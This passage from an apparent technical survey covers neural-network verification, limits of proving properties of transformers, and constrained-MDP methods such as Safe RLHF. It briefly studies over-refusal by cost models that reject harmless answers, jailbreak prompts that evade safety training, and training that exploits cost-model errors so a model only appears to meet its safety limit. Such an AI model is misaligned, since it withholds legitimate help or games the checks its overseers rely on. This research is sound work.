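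The property to prove is that y stays below 2.5. The quickest method is interval arithmetic. Both totals lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU is at most 2 and y is at most 4. This bound is too loose, because the first unit reaches 2 only if x2 is 1 and the second only if x2 is −1.

A linear relaxation does better. It drops the requirement that a be a whole number and allows any value from 0 to 1. The constraints then let the output of a unit rise as far as the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, which here has height v/2 + 1. Adding the lines for both units gives

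y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The bound of 3 is still above 2.5. The relaxed program reaches it at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0 with a = 0.75 for both units, so that each contributes 1.5 instead of its true output of 1.

Branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig published for integer programs in 1960, removes such fractional solutions by splitting the problem. If the first unit is off, it contributes nothing, and the line for the second unit gives y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1, which is at most 2, so this branch needs no further splitting. If the first unit is on, the relaxation still allows 3, at x1 = x2 = 1, so the verifier splits this branch on the second unit. With both units on, y = 2 × x1, and with only the first on, y = x1 + x2. Neither exceeds 2. The input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 produces 2, so 2 is the true maximum. Of the three calculations, only this third one proves the property.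 It took three final branches instead of one for each of the four on/off combinations. In a large network, closing a branch early can rule out an enormous number of combinations without checking each one.

Two other techniques reduce the branching. Bound tightening computes better values of l and u before the search starts. If x1 lay between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both totals would always be positive, and the problem would need no binary variables. A cutting plane is an extra constraint that every true solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. In the example, x1 is at most 1, so ReLU(x1 + x2) never exceeds 1 + x2 and ReLU(x1 − x2) never exceeds 1 − x2. Adding these two cuts gives y ≤ 2 without branching. General MILP solvers, such as the commercial program Gurobi, combine all these methods.

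### Exact results for digit classifiers

Several groups, including the integer-programming specialist Matteo Fischetti with Jason Jo, encoded ReLU networks as MILPs at about the same time. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) made the approach much faster. The main work in its verifier, MIPVerify, is computing the bounds l and u on each unit's input. MIPVerify starts with interval arithmetic and solves linear programs for tighter bounds only if the intervals don't settle whether a unit is on or off. It computes the bounds only over images near the one being checked, and keeps separate values for l and u.

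They tested how much each choice mattered by removing it. On one MNIST digit classifier, the full verifier took 3.52 seconds per image on average. Using linear programs for every bound raised this to 7.77 seconds. Computing bounds for all possible images raised it to 57.96 seconds, on top of an hour of preparation. Replacing l and u with a single symmetric bound, as three of the four earlier MILP verifiers had done, slowed it most, raising the average to 4,598 seconds, or about 77 minutes.

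Good bounds matter so much because they determine whether most units are on or off before the search begins. Of the classifier's 4,804 units, only about 121 per image remained undetermined. For the median image, the solver didn't need to branch at all.

The main alternative at the time was Reluplex, a 2017 verifier by Guy Katz and colleagues that adapts methods for checking logical formulas. MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest change that makes a digit classifier give a chosen wrong answer. Tjeng and colleagues took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the computers may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

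For the same classifier, they found that an attacker who could change each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could get exactly 4.38% of test images misclassified. This includes the 1.89% that the network got wrong without any attack. PGD had found 4.11%, and the best earlier proof had shown only that the figure was at most 5.82%. PGD did worse when attackers could make larger changes. For a similar network with a limit of 0.4, PGD found 39.22% and the exact figure was 48.98%, so PGD missed about a fifth of the vulnerable images.

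The largest network tested had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 photographs. The verifier reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of the images, but the network misclassified 72.93% of them even without an attack. It had been trained in a way meant to make proofs easy, and this training also greatly affects the verifier's speed. For one design of digit classifier, using adversarial training instead left about 546 units per image undecided and raised the average time from 3.52 to 135.74 seconds. The verifier could only narrow the share of images vulnerable to attack on that adversarially trained network to between 4.21% and 7.21%.

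### Stronger formulations

MILP solvers work best when the relaxation is close to the true problem. The ideal relaxation is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains every true combination of inputs and output. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018) showed in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* that the standard encoding achieves this for a unit with one input but not for a unit with several, because l and u bound only the total and not the separate inputs.

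The resulting error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a unit adds up 784 inputs, one for each pixel in an MNIST image, and each input lies between −0.1 and 0.1. If the inputs alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, their sum and the true output are both 0. The convex hull allows only 0 at this point, but the standard relaxation allows any value from 0 to 39.2.

Anderson and colleagues derived the constraints that close this gap for a single unit. The cuts y ≤ 1 + x2 and y ≤ 1 − x2 for the two units of the small example belong to this family. A unit with n non-zero weights has 2ⁿ such constraints, too many to list when the input is an image. The solver begins without them, and a routine searches for one that the current relaxed solution violates, in time proportional to the number of inputs. On MNIST, a few rounds of these cuts reduced Gurobi's solving time by orders of magnitude.

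This is OR in the narrowest sense, because it answers a standard question of integer programming, how to describe a convex hull, for a new object. *Neural Network Verification as Piecewise Linear Optimization* (Anh-Nguyen and Huchette, 2022) extended the answer to networks that store each value in a few bits, as devices with little memory often require. The output of each unit in these networks jumps between levels instead of bending once, so the earlier cuts didn't apply. Both papers give the best possible description of only one unit at a time. Combining these descriptions doesn't give the convex hull of the whole network, so a solver still has to branch.

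### From solvers to graphics processors

The bound of 3 in the small example didn't require a solver. We only had to replace each ReLU with a straight line, add terms, and check the sign of each remaining coefficient. These steps use the same multiplications and additions that graphics processors (GPUs) perform when they train networks. A method called CROWN applies the steps layer by layer, from the output back to the input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how later versions added the parts of a MILP solver that CROWN lacked.

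The first addition, α-CROWN, improves the relaxation. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU's graph, so the verifier is free to adjust the slopes until the final bound is as tight as possible. The second, β-CROWN, adds branch and bound and handles each branch's conditions with Lagrange multipliers. Suppose a branch requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and the verifier needs an upper bound on 2 × x1 + x2. Over the whole input box the maximum is 3, but it occurs at x1 = x2 = 1, outside the branch. With a price β on x1 + x2, the quantity to maximize becomes

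(2 − β) × x1 + (1 − β) × x2.

At β = 1 only x1 remains, so the bound is 1, which is the true maximum within the branch. Any β of zero or more gives a valid bound, though a poor choice makes it looser. The verifier can therefore use fast, approximate methods to choose β for thousands of branches at once. The extensions GCP-CROWN and BICCOS also reintroduced cutting planes. The combined program is called α,β-CROWN.

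*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, reuses constraints that were previously computed and thrown away, and solves for a single multiplier instead of a full linear program. Its routine is about 880 times faster than Gurobi at comparable accuracy, and on one set of problems it removed up to 96% of the branches. General solvers are slower because they handle any linear program, while the new routines exploit the simple shape of one kind. The search still relies on ideas from integer programming.

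### The 2026 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP has compared verifiers since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report a main track of 3,373 instances in 24 groups. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The best tool in each group scores 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

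| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Uses Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | For some problems |
| vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | Yes |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | No |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | Yes |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | No |

The winner solved 94% of the instances. That isn't a success rate for neural networks in general, because the participants vote on which groups of instances count and several proposers had removed inputs that were too easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that runs PGD and then CROWN without branching, found nearly as many counterexamples as the winner but barely a quarter as many proofs. The difference is partly due to hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a GPU, but the comparison suggests that search methods from integer programming matter mainly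 for proofs.

The last column is based on the teams' own descriptions. According to these, Bright, in seventh place, also needs Gurobi, and ACT and nnenum can use it. The organizers' summary table lists Gurobi only for α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and, optionally, ACT. The winner still uses a mixed-integer formulation for smaller networks.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University wrote the neural network verifier vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It combines MILP solving, bound propagation and its own branch and bound on GPUs. Writing a competitive verifier used to take a research group years, so such agents may greatly reduce the effort needed to apply these methods to new problems.

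Some of the networks have real safety functions. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 small networks that tell aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, and an engineer can write some of its properties as limits on five inputs and five outputs. Early attempts to prove such properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 time limit was 116 seconds. The largest network, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters. Its 18 instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

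Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a report that none exists is only as reliable as the tool that made it, because the competition doesn't yet require a checkable record. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, one for α,β-CROWN and none for vibecheck. One of their longer-term goals is to require proofs that a separate program can check, which would give verification something like the certificate that the simplex method supplies.

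### Training networks for proof

Certified training, unlike adversarial training, lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low bound comes close to proving that the network is robust. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, contributed six image classifiers trained this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per classifier, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

With attacks limited to changing each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255, the standard CIFAR-10 network classified 83.54% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier proved that 66.04% would stay correct under any such attack. With a limit of 8, the figures were 57.19% and 35.49%. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, they were 41.21% and 27.81% with a limit of only 1.

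Making a network's robustness provable greatly reduces its accuracy. At the same limit of 8, the best adversarially trained model keeps about 75% accuracy under attack and 94% without one. The 75% is unproven, but a developer who needs a useful classifier will usually accept the risk. Larger networks don't always raise proven accuracy. At a limit of 2, a wider network had higher ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but lower proven accuracy (60.28%), partly because the verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the images.

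### Why language models are harder

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can need exponential time in the worst case. This is the usual objection to verifying large models, but it is weaker than it sounds because the worst case needn't be typical. MIPVerify, for example, solved the median digit without branching, even though its problem is also NP-complete. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), complexity is why the leading verifiers usually give up completeness on large networks. They never certify a false property but may return "unknown".

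Memory is a more practical limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 gigabytes on one GPU to verify a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 units. Splitting the calculation between two GPUs halved the memory used on each, but in deeper networks they had to use intervals in places, which made the bounds much looser. Splitting only the storage of the weights kept the bounds identical but saved less memory. Developers already spread the training of large models over many processors, so more money and engineering could ease this problem.

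Language models differ from VGGNet16 in their arithmetic. Size alone can't be the main obstacle, since VGGNet16 has more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million. Language models are transformers, whose central component is the attention head. For each token, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and multiplies it by the keys of that token and the earlier ones to get scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs a weighted average of further numbers from those tokens. Neither the multiplication nor the softmax consists of straight pieces, so the exact encoding with binary variables doesn't apply.

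Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) say in *Vertex-Softmax* that the softmax makes such proofs difficult, and note that exact methods such as MILP don't scale to it. They found a fast way to compute the softmax's exact worst case when each score has a known range. For a small classifier that distinguishes only the digits 0 and 1, their method raised the share of images with a proof from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and the same limit on changes, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%.

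Ataei (2026) argues in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that the deeper problem is the multiplication of queries and keys. Suppose a query q and a key k are single numbers between −1 and 1. Their product is 1 at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so any linear upper bound must be at least 1 at both points, and therefore at least 1 halfway between them, where the true product is 0. Ataei proved that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with two tokens if the query can vary, but efficient if the query is fixed. The two accounts are compatible, since a loose softmax bound rules out proofs that a tighter bound would allow, and the product makes some proofs hard for any method.

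Experiments on real language models are still modest. Ataei used conic programming, an extension of linear programming, to bound the output of each of the 144 attention heads in the smallest GPT-2, one at a time. When a head's inputs could move by 0.1% of their size, every bound was accurate to within 10% of the output's possible range. When the inputs could move by 1%, the bounds were that accurate in only 37% of cases. They were always tighter than CROWN's, but a typical calculation took 22 seconds with 5 tokens and 382 seconds with 13. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports similar difficulties one layer into the same model. For very small changes, CROWN certified 0.2% of one kind of query and a more precise method certified 47.9%. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026), whose largest test model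 was the compact TinyBERT, describes the field as "at a very early stage".

Rounding can also undermine a proof, though this is a minor problem with known remedies. The theory assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round each result, and a solver stops when its answer is close enough. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run on small artificial heads, Ataei's solver returned a supposed upper limit that was below an attainable value. A slightly looser bound, which stays valid whatever the solver returns, fixed this. VNN-COMP had to change its rules because an earlier tolerance for rounding could make two contradictory answers both count as correct.

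The most serious obstacle is stating the property to be proved. "The label is still 7" is a simple comparison of outputs, but nobody has written a formula that is true of harmful text and false of harmless text. Even with such a formula, the set of inputs would be a problem. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that treats the model as a black box can't cover the astronomical number of possible requests. It needs a set of inputs with structure it can exploit.

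The VNN-COMP benchmark safeNLP came from an effort to prove that a chatbot would recognize questions about whether it is human, or requests for medical advice. Its designers took example sentences, generated variants with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier has to prove that a small network, with 128 hidden units, gives the right label everywhere in the box around those numbers. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new paraphrase may land outside the box. Such a network could still be useful as a filter in front of a larger system, as the designers suggest.

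### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers would rather prove properties of an AI system's behaviour than of the network inside it. David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues described this approach in 2024 as guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

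The approach avoids several of the obstacles above. A large model could propose a plan or a small controller, and the proof would concern only the proposal, so the large model's size and attention heads would be irrelevant. Any method of finding the proof would be acceptable, as long as a simple and trustworthy program could check the result.

Two groups of VNN-COMP problems have the same three parts on a small scale and show the remaining difficulty. In one, the verifier must prove that a neural controller keeps a drone stable. The world model is a second network trained to imitate the drone's motion, so a proof does not apply to a real drone that moves differently. The other group concerns optimal power flow, the problem of running an electricity grid at the lowest cost. A network predicts solutions, and the verifier checks them against limits on voltages, generators and power lines. OR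 researchers and engineers wrote these limits as constraints long ago, so the specification already exists.

Guaranteed safe AI still requires a definition of harm, and it also requires an accurate model of the world. For an assistant that answers any request, that model would have to cover the people who read the answers and what they do next. The approach therefore looks promising for power grids, aircraft and other engineered systems with known physics and written limits, but it remains a research proposal for general-purpose language models.

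### Direct transfer, with credit to formal methods

OR methods transferred directly to the study of small piecewise-linear networks. MIPVerify uses a MILP solver, and integer-programming researchers such as Joey Huchette and Juan Pablo Vielma developed stronger formulations. Anh-Nguyen worked in a university department with operations research in its name.

Credit for this work belongs to both OR and formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Formal methods researchers built Reluplex, proved the complexity result and wrote some of the first MILP encodings. The competition uses a language for stating properties that derives from one for logical solvers, and its results appear alongside a major conference on computer-aided verification. NeuralSAT and PyRAT also build mainly on ideas from formal methods.

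The GPU verifiers are mainly a borrowed formulation, since they reimplement branch and bound, multipliers and cuts in new software, although several also call Gurobi. Ataei's use of conic solvers on language models is again direct transfer, but it covers only single attention heads in an old model. Proofs of this kind have not become part of mainstream alignment work.

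## Constrained Markov decision processes and limits on harmful output

Verification aims to prove that a property holds for every allowed input. When a system takes many actions whose results depend partly on chance, a limit on average harm is often more practical. The standard OR model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which the goal is to maximize expected reward while keeping expected cost within a set limit. Safety researchers first applied CMDPs to simulated robots and later to language models, where the cost measures how harmful an answer is.

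### Rewards, costs and a budget

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, define a Markov decision process by five things: the possible states, the possible actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, the reward r for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected discounted reward

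J_R(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 10 in total. A CMDP adds a cost for each action in each state and a budget d. If J_C(π) is the expected discounted cost, the problem is

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the budget into a price:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d).

Training then alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy at the current price. The second changes the price according to

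new λ = max(0, λ + η × (J_C(π) − d)),

where η is a small step size. The price rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls while the policy stays below it, but never drops under zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. Programs usually learn two predictions for it, one of future reward and one of future cost.

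Suppose an agent can take a risky action, which gives a reward of 10 and causes 1 unit of harm, or a safe one, which gives a reward of 4 and causes no harm. A constraint limits expected harm to 0.2 units. If the agent takes the risky action with probability p, its expected reward is 4 + 6p and its expected harm is p. The best policy therefore takes the risky action 20% of the time, for an expected reward of 5.2.

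The multiplier is 6 because an extra unit of budget would be worth 6. With a penalty of λ per unit of cost, the risky action is worth 10 − λ. The agent always takes the risk if λ is below 6 and never does if λ is above 6. At exactly 6, both actions are worth 4, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 20% mix to any other. The smoky furnace was easier to regulate because each extra hour added less profit than the one before, so the right charge led to a single best number of hours. Here each extra use of the risky action adds the same reward, so no fixed penalty by itself makes the agent choose the 20% mix.

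Adjusting the multiplier solves this only on average. Suppose λ starts at 5.9 and η is 1. The agent takes the risk and exceeds the budget by 0.8, so λ rises to 6.7. It then plays safe for four rounds, staying 0.2 under budget each time, which brings λ back to 5.9. The agent takes the risk in one round out of five, which is the right frequency, but whenever training stops, the final policy either always takes the risk or never does. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update for language models, designed to make the last policy converge, not just the average.

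### From telephone networks to simulated robots

OR researchers could solve small CMDPs long before machine learning researchers took them up. In 1960 Alan Manne showed how to write a Markov decision process as a linear program. Each unknown is the frequency with which the system is in a given state and takes a given action there. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so a budget adds only one linear constraint. In the example, the frequencies of the two actions sum to 1, and the budget limits the first to 0.2.

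Cyrus Derman and other OR researchers studied such constraints in the 1960s. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) collected and extended the theory. Altman worked on telecommunication networks, whose operators may want to carry as much data as possible while keeping delays on phone calls below a limit. According to the theory, a problem with one constraint has an optimal policy that chooses at random in at most one state, much as the agent in the example does.

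The linear program needs a variable for every pair of state and action, which is impractical for a robot with many joints. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), by Joshua Achiam and colleagues, cites Altman's book and represents the policy with a neural network instead. Each update uses simple approximations of the reward and the cost. These are reliable only near the current policy, so the method limits how far each update can move it. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on how far an update can exceed the budget.

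In 2019 Alex Ray, Achiam and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach targets, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. They proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state the problem of safe exploration, which *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, co-written by Amodei, had described in 2016. In their tests, the simpler method of adjusting a multiplier kept robots within the safety constraints more reliably than Constrained Policy Optimization did. Researchers at OpenAI, a leading developer of language models, therefore knew the formulation well before anyone combined it with human feedback.

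### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University (2023) describe their method as the first to integrate safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. They take the definition of a constrained Markov decision process from Altman. The request is the state and the whole answer is the action, so each problem has only one step. The method doesn't cover conversations with several turns, and it leaves most of the theory about sequences of decisions unused.

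Ordinary RLHF collects a single preference between answers, which mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. For the question "How to become a serial killer", a detailed reply is more helpful, but a refusal is less harmful. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge the two qualities separately. The workers first marked each answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between workers was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference.

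The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm rankings and the safety labels train a cost model C, with a loss that has two parts:

- for each pair, −log σ(C(more harmful answer) − C(less harmful answer));
- for each answer, −log σ(s × C(answer)), where s is +1 if workers marked the answer harmful and −1 if they marked it safe.

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^−x). The first part ranks answers, and the second sets zero as the boundary between safe and harmful answers. A harmful answer with a cost of 2 adds 0.13 to the second part, while one with a cost of −2 adds 2.13. Without that boundary, a cost budget would have no clear meaning.

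Dai and colleagues first wrote the constraint for individual answers: every answer to every request should have a cost of at most zero. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and replaced it with a limit on the average,

maximize expected reward subject to expected cost + d ≤ 0,

where a larger d makes the limit stricter. (This d has the opposite sign from a budget.) The program then alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier.

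Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and put it through three rounds of labelling and training. From the second round on, they also attacked the model and trained it on the requests that had exposed failures. On the evaluation set, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also compared the models directly, and the researchers converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The final model scored 364 points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, which correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

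These gains are large, but they don't show how much the constraint contributed, because the three rounds also added new data and new attacks. Two narrower comparisons are more informative. In the first, Dai and colleagues trained a model with ordinary RLHF on answers from the first round, using one overall preference for each pair. The model became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

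The other comparison kept the separate reward and cost models but fixed the penalty on cost at one of seven weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less sacrificed harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as the judge, still rated the results below those of the adjustable multiplier. A value between those tested, such as 3, might have closed the gap. Even so, the adjustable multiplier found a good balance in one training run instead of one for each candidate weight.

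### What an average allows

The agent in the example stays within its budget and still causes harm in one case out of five, which would be 200,000 times in a million requests. Under an expected-cost limit, many small harms can also count the same as one large one. For example, a cost of 0.2 on every answer uses as much of the budget as a cost of 20 on one answer in a hundred.

Safe RLHF has a further difficulty because it assigns safe answers negative costs. Nine answers at −1 and one at +9 average zero, so very cautious replies to nine people can offset a seriously harmful reply to a tenth. A developer can make the limit stricter, which makes harmful answers rarer, but the constraint still doesn't limit the cost of any single answer.

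Average limits work well for some harms, such as air pollution, where a regulator may reasonably care about a city's total and not about each chimney. The same could be true of mildly rude replies. But average limits are a poor fit for instructions that could help someone kill. Researchers have since tried to strengthen the limit in several ways, most of which address only part of the problem.

### Testing the limit before release

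A training run may appear to meet its budget only because the sample of requests was lucky. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a Seldonian algorithm, a type that Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019 and named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines unacceptable behaviour and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. The algorithm must keep the probability of returning an unacceptable solution at or below δ, and it may return "No Solution Found" instead.

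Chittepu and colleagues set part of the data aside. They train the model on the rest under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the cost's standard deviation to its average. Then they test the finished model on the reserved requests and accept it only if

average cost + t × standard deviation ÷ √(number of requests)

stays within the limit, where t depends on δ. Suppose the limit is zero, the average is −0.1, the standard deviation is 2 and δ is 10%, which makes t about 1.28. With 400 requests the bound is 0.028, so the model fails the test even though its average looks safe. With 1,600 requests and the same average, the bound is −0.036 and the model passes.

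In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and δ at 10%, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time. In a single run at each of five limits, the method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' answers to 100 requests and judged the new method's answer less harmful on 46 and more harmful on 29.

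The guarantee is useful but narrow. It covers only the average score from the learned cost model, so an agent that takes the risk just under 20% of the time could pass. It also assumes that users will send the same kinds of requests after release as before. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, and attackers are the users most likely to do so.

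### Penalizing only the excess

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, remove the adjustable multiplier. Their training objective is

expected reward − λ × max(0, expected cost − d),

with λ fixed. The penalty applies only to cost above the budget. In the two-action example with λ at 10, taking the risk 20% of the time earns the full 5.2, while always taking it earns 10 − 10 × 0.8 = 2. Any λ above 6 gives the right answer, so the designer no longer has to find an exact price. This is an exact penalty, a technique that Willard Zangwill described in the OR journal *Management Science* in 1967.

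Pandit and colleagues proved that the best policy under this objective exceeds the budget by at most ε if λ is at least the maximum reward divided by ε. With rewards up to 10 and an ε of 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. They chose a moderate value by experiment, so the theorem gives only a loose bound for the models they trained. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which is unlikely for a large network.

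People compared the method with Safe RLHF on 1,172 requests. They judged its answers less harmful on 677, more harmful on 455 and equally harmful on 40. They also found its answers more helpful on 602 requests and less helpful on 503. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get around a model's safety training, 106 of its answers were safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF, according to Pandit and colleagues' own cost model. They had also replaced Safe RLHF's cost model for training, so the results don't show how much the new penalty helped. They note that the limit still applies to the average across answers, because they expect enforcing it on each answer to make training brittle.

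### Comparing whole distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) rank each model's answers from mildest to most harmful and compare the new model's costs with the starting model's at each rank, rather than relying on average cost. If the new model's cost is no higher at any rank, its answers are safer in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. Darinka Dentcheva and Andrzej Ruszczyński introduced dominance constraints into stochastic optimization in 2003.

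Suppose the starting model gives four equally likely answers with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 4. A new model with costs of −2, −2, −2 and 8 has a lower average, 0.5 instead of 1, but it fails the dominance test because its worst answer is more harmful. A model with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 3 passes.

Chittepu and colleagues train with a constraint that is weaker than dominance. It adds up the improvements across ranks, leaving out any rank at which the new model is worse, and requires the total to exceed a threshold. In the example, the model with the very harmful answer scores 1.5 and the one that passes the dominance test scores 0.25. Giving weight only to the worst answers corrects this. If only the most harmful quarter counts, the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1. This weighting corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases.

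The results fit this analysis. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 97% of answers as safe under CVaR weighting, 93% under Safe RLHF and 92% under equal weights. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but, as its designers intended, a lower cost among its worst answers. It was also less helpful.

GPT-4o-mini, acting as an independent judge, compared the models' answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that none of them had seen in training. It preferred the CVaR version's answers in 28.6% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 24.9%, and called the rest ties. Results varied by several points between training runs, so the difference is not a clear advantage. Another weighting, which rises steadily towards the worst answers, had a somewhat larger lead over Safe RLHF, 28.0% to 19.9%.

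### Setting the price after training

Retraining a model whenever a safety limit changes is expensive. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model unchanged. It writes several answers to each request, and a program picks the one with the highest value of

reward − λ × cost.

The multiplier λ, called a "shadow price" in operations research, is chosen beforehand on a small set of sample requests. Expected cost never increases as λ rises, so a simple search finds the value of λ at which the average cost just meets the limit.

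A fixed price works here because RLHF penalizes drift from the starting model, and the selection process imitates that penalty. Suppose the starting model takes the risky action half the time and the penalty's weight β is 1. At a price of λ, the best policy then takes the risk with probability σ(6 − λ), which is 27% at a price of 7, 12% at a price of 8 and exactly 20% at about 7.4. The drift penalty has the same effect as the furnace's diminishing profits, so each price now leads to a single policy.

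For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the calibrated penalty on harm was 0.6. Lower penalties broke the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness more than necessary. On 1,024 test requests scored by separate reward and cost models, the calibrated method did best among those that don't change the model's weights, but Safe RLHF still offered the best balance overall. GPT-4o-mini's scores differed little between penalties. Its helpfulness and harmlessness scores were strongly correlated (0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models), so both may have reflected general quality.

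The method is easy to adjust, but each request takes more computation because the model has to write several answers. The limit also still applies only to the average cost. To control individual answers, a developer could have the same program reject any answer above a maximum cost, using the cost model as a filter.

### A learned measure of harm

All four methods limit a cost that a learned model estimates, and the estimate can be wrong. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, and it accepted only 94 as safe. Their own cost model accepted 786, and human experts also judged 714 of those safe. The older model had therefore rejected more than 600 harmless answers. For example, it wrongly rejected a reply that advised a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock. On XSTest, a benchmark with many harmless requests that contain alarming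 words, the older model scored 0.07, compared with 0.89 for human judgement.

They blame sensitivity to keywords and the use of rankings. When workers rank two harmless answers, the training loss raises the cost assigned to the slightly worse one, even above zero. Six answers to one request produce 15 comparisons but only six safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. They train their cost model on the labels alone.

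Pandit and colleagues, who reported these figures, designed a rival method. Dai and colleagues reported better results, with their final cost model classifying about 86% of test answers correctly. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because Dai and colleagues tested on data like their training data, while Pandit and colleagues included many jailbreaks and harmless uses of sensitive words. But a safety limit also has to hold for requests unlike those in the training data.

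Cost models can make a language model less helpful by rejecting safe answers, or less safe by accepting harmful ones. For each of the two cost models, experts judged roughly 9% of the answers it had accepted from the Safe RLHF model to be unsafe. A language model could therefore appear to satisfy its constraint while actually violating it. Training can make this worse by favouring answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe, as also happens with learned rewards, and a better optimization method can't correct the cost model's errors.

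### What developers have published

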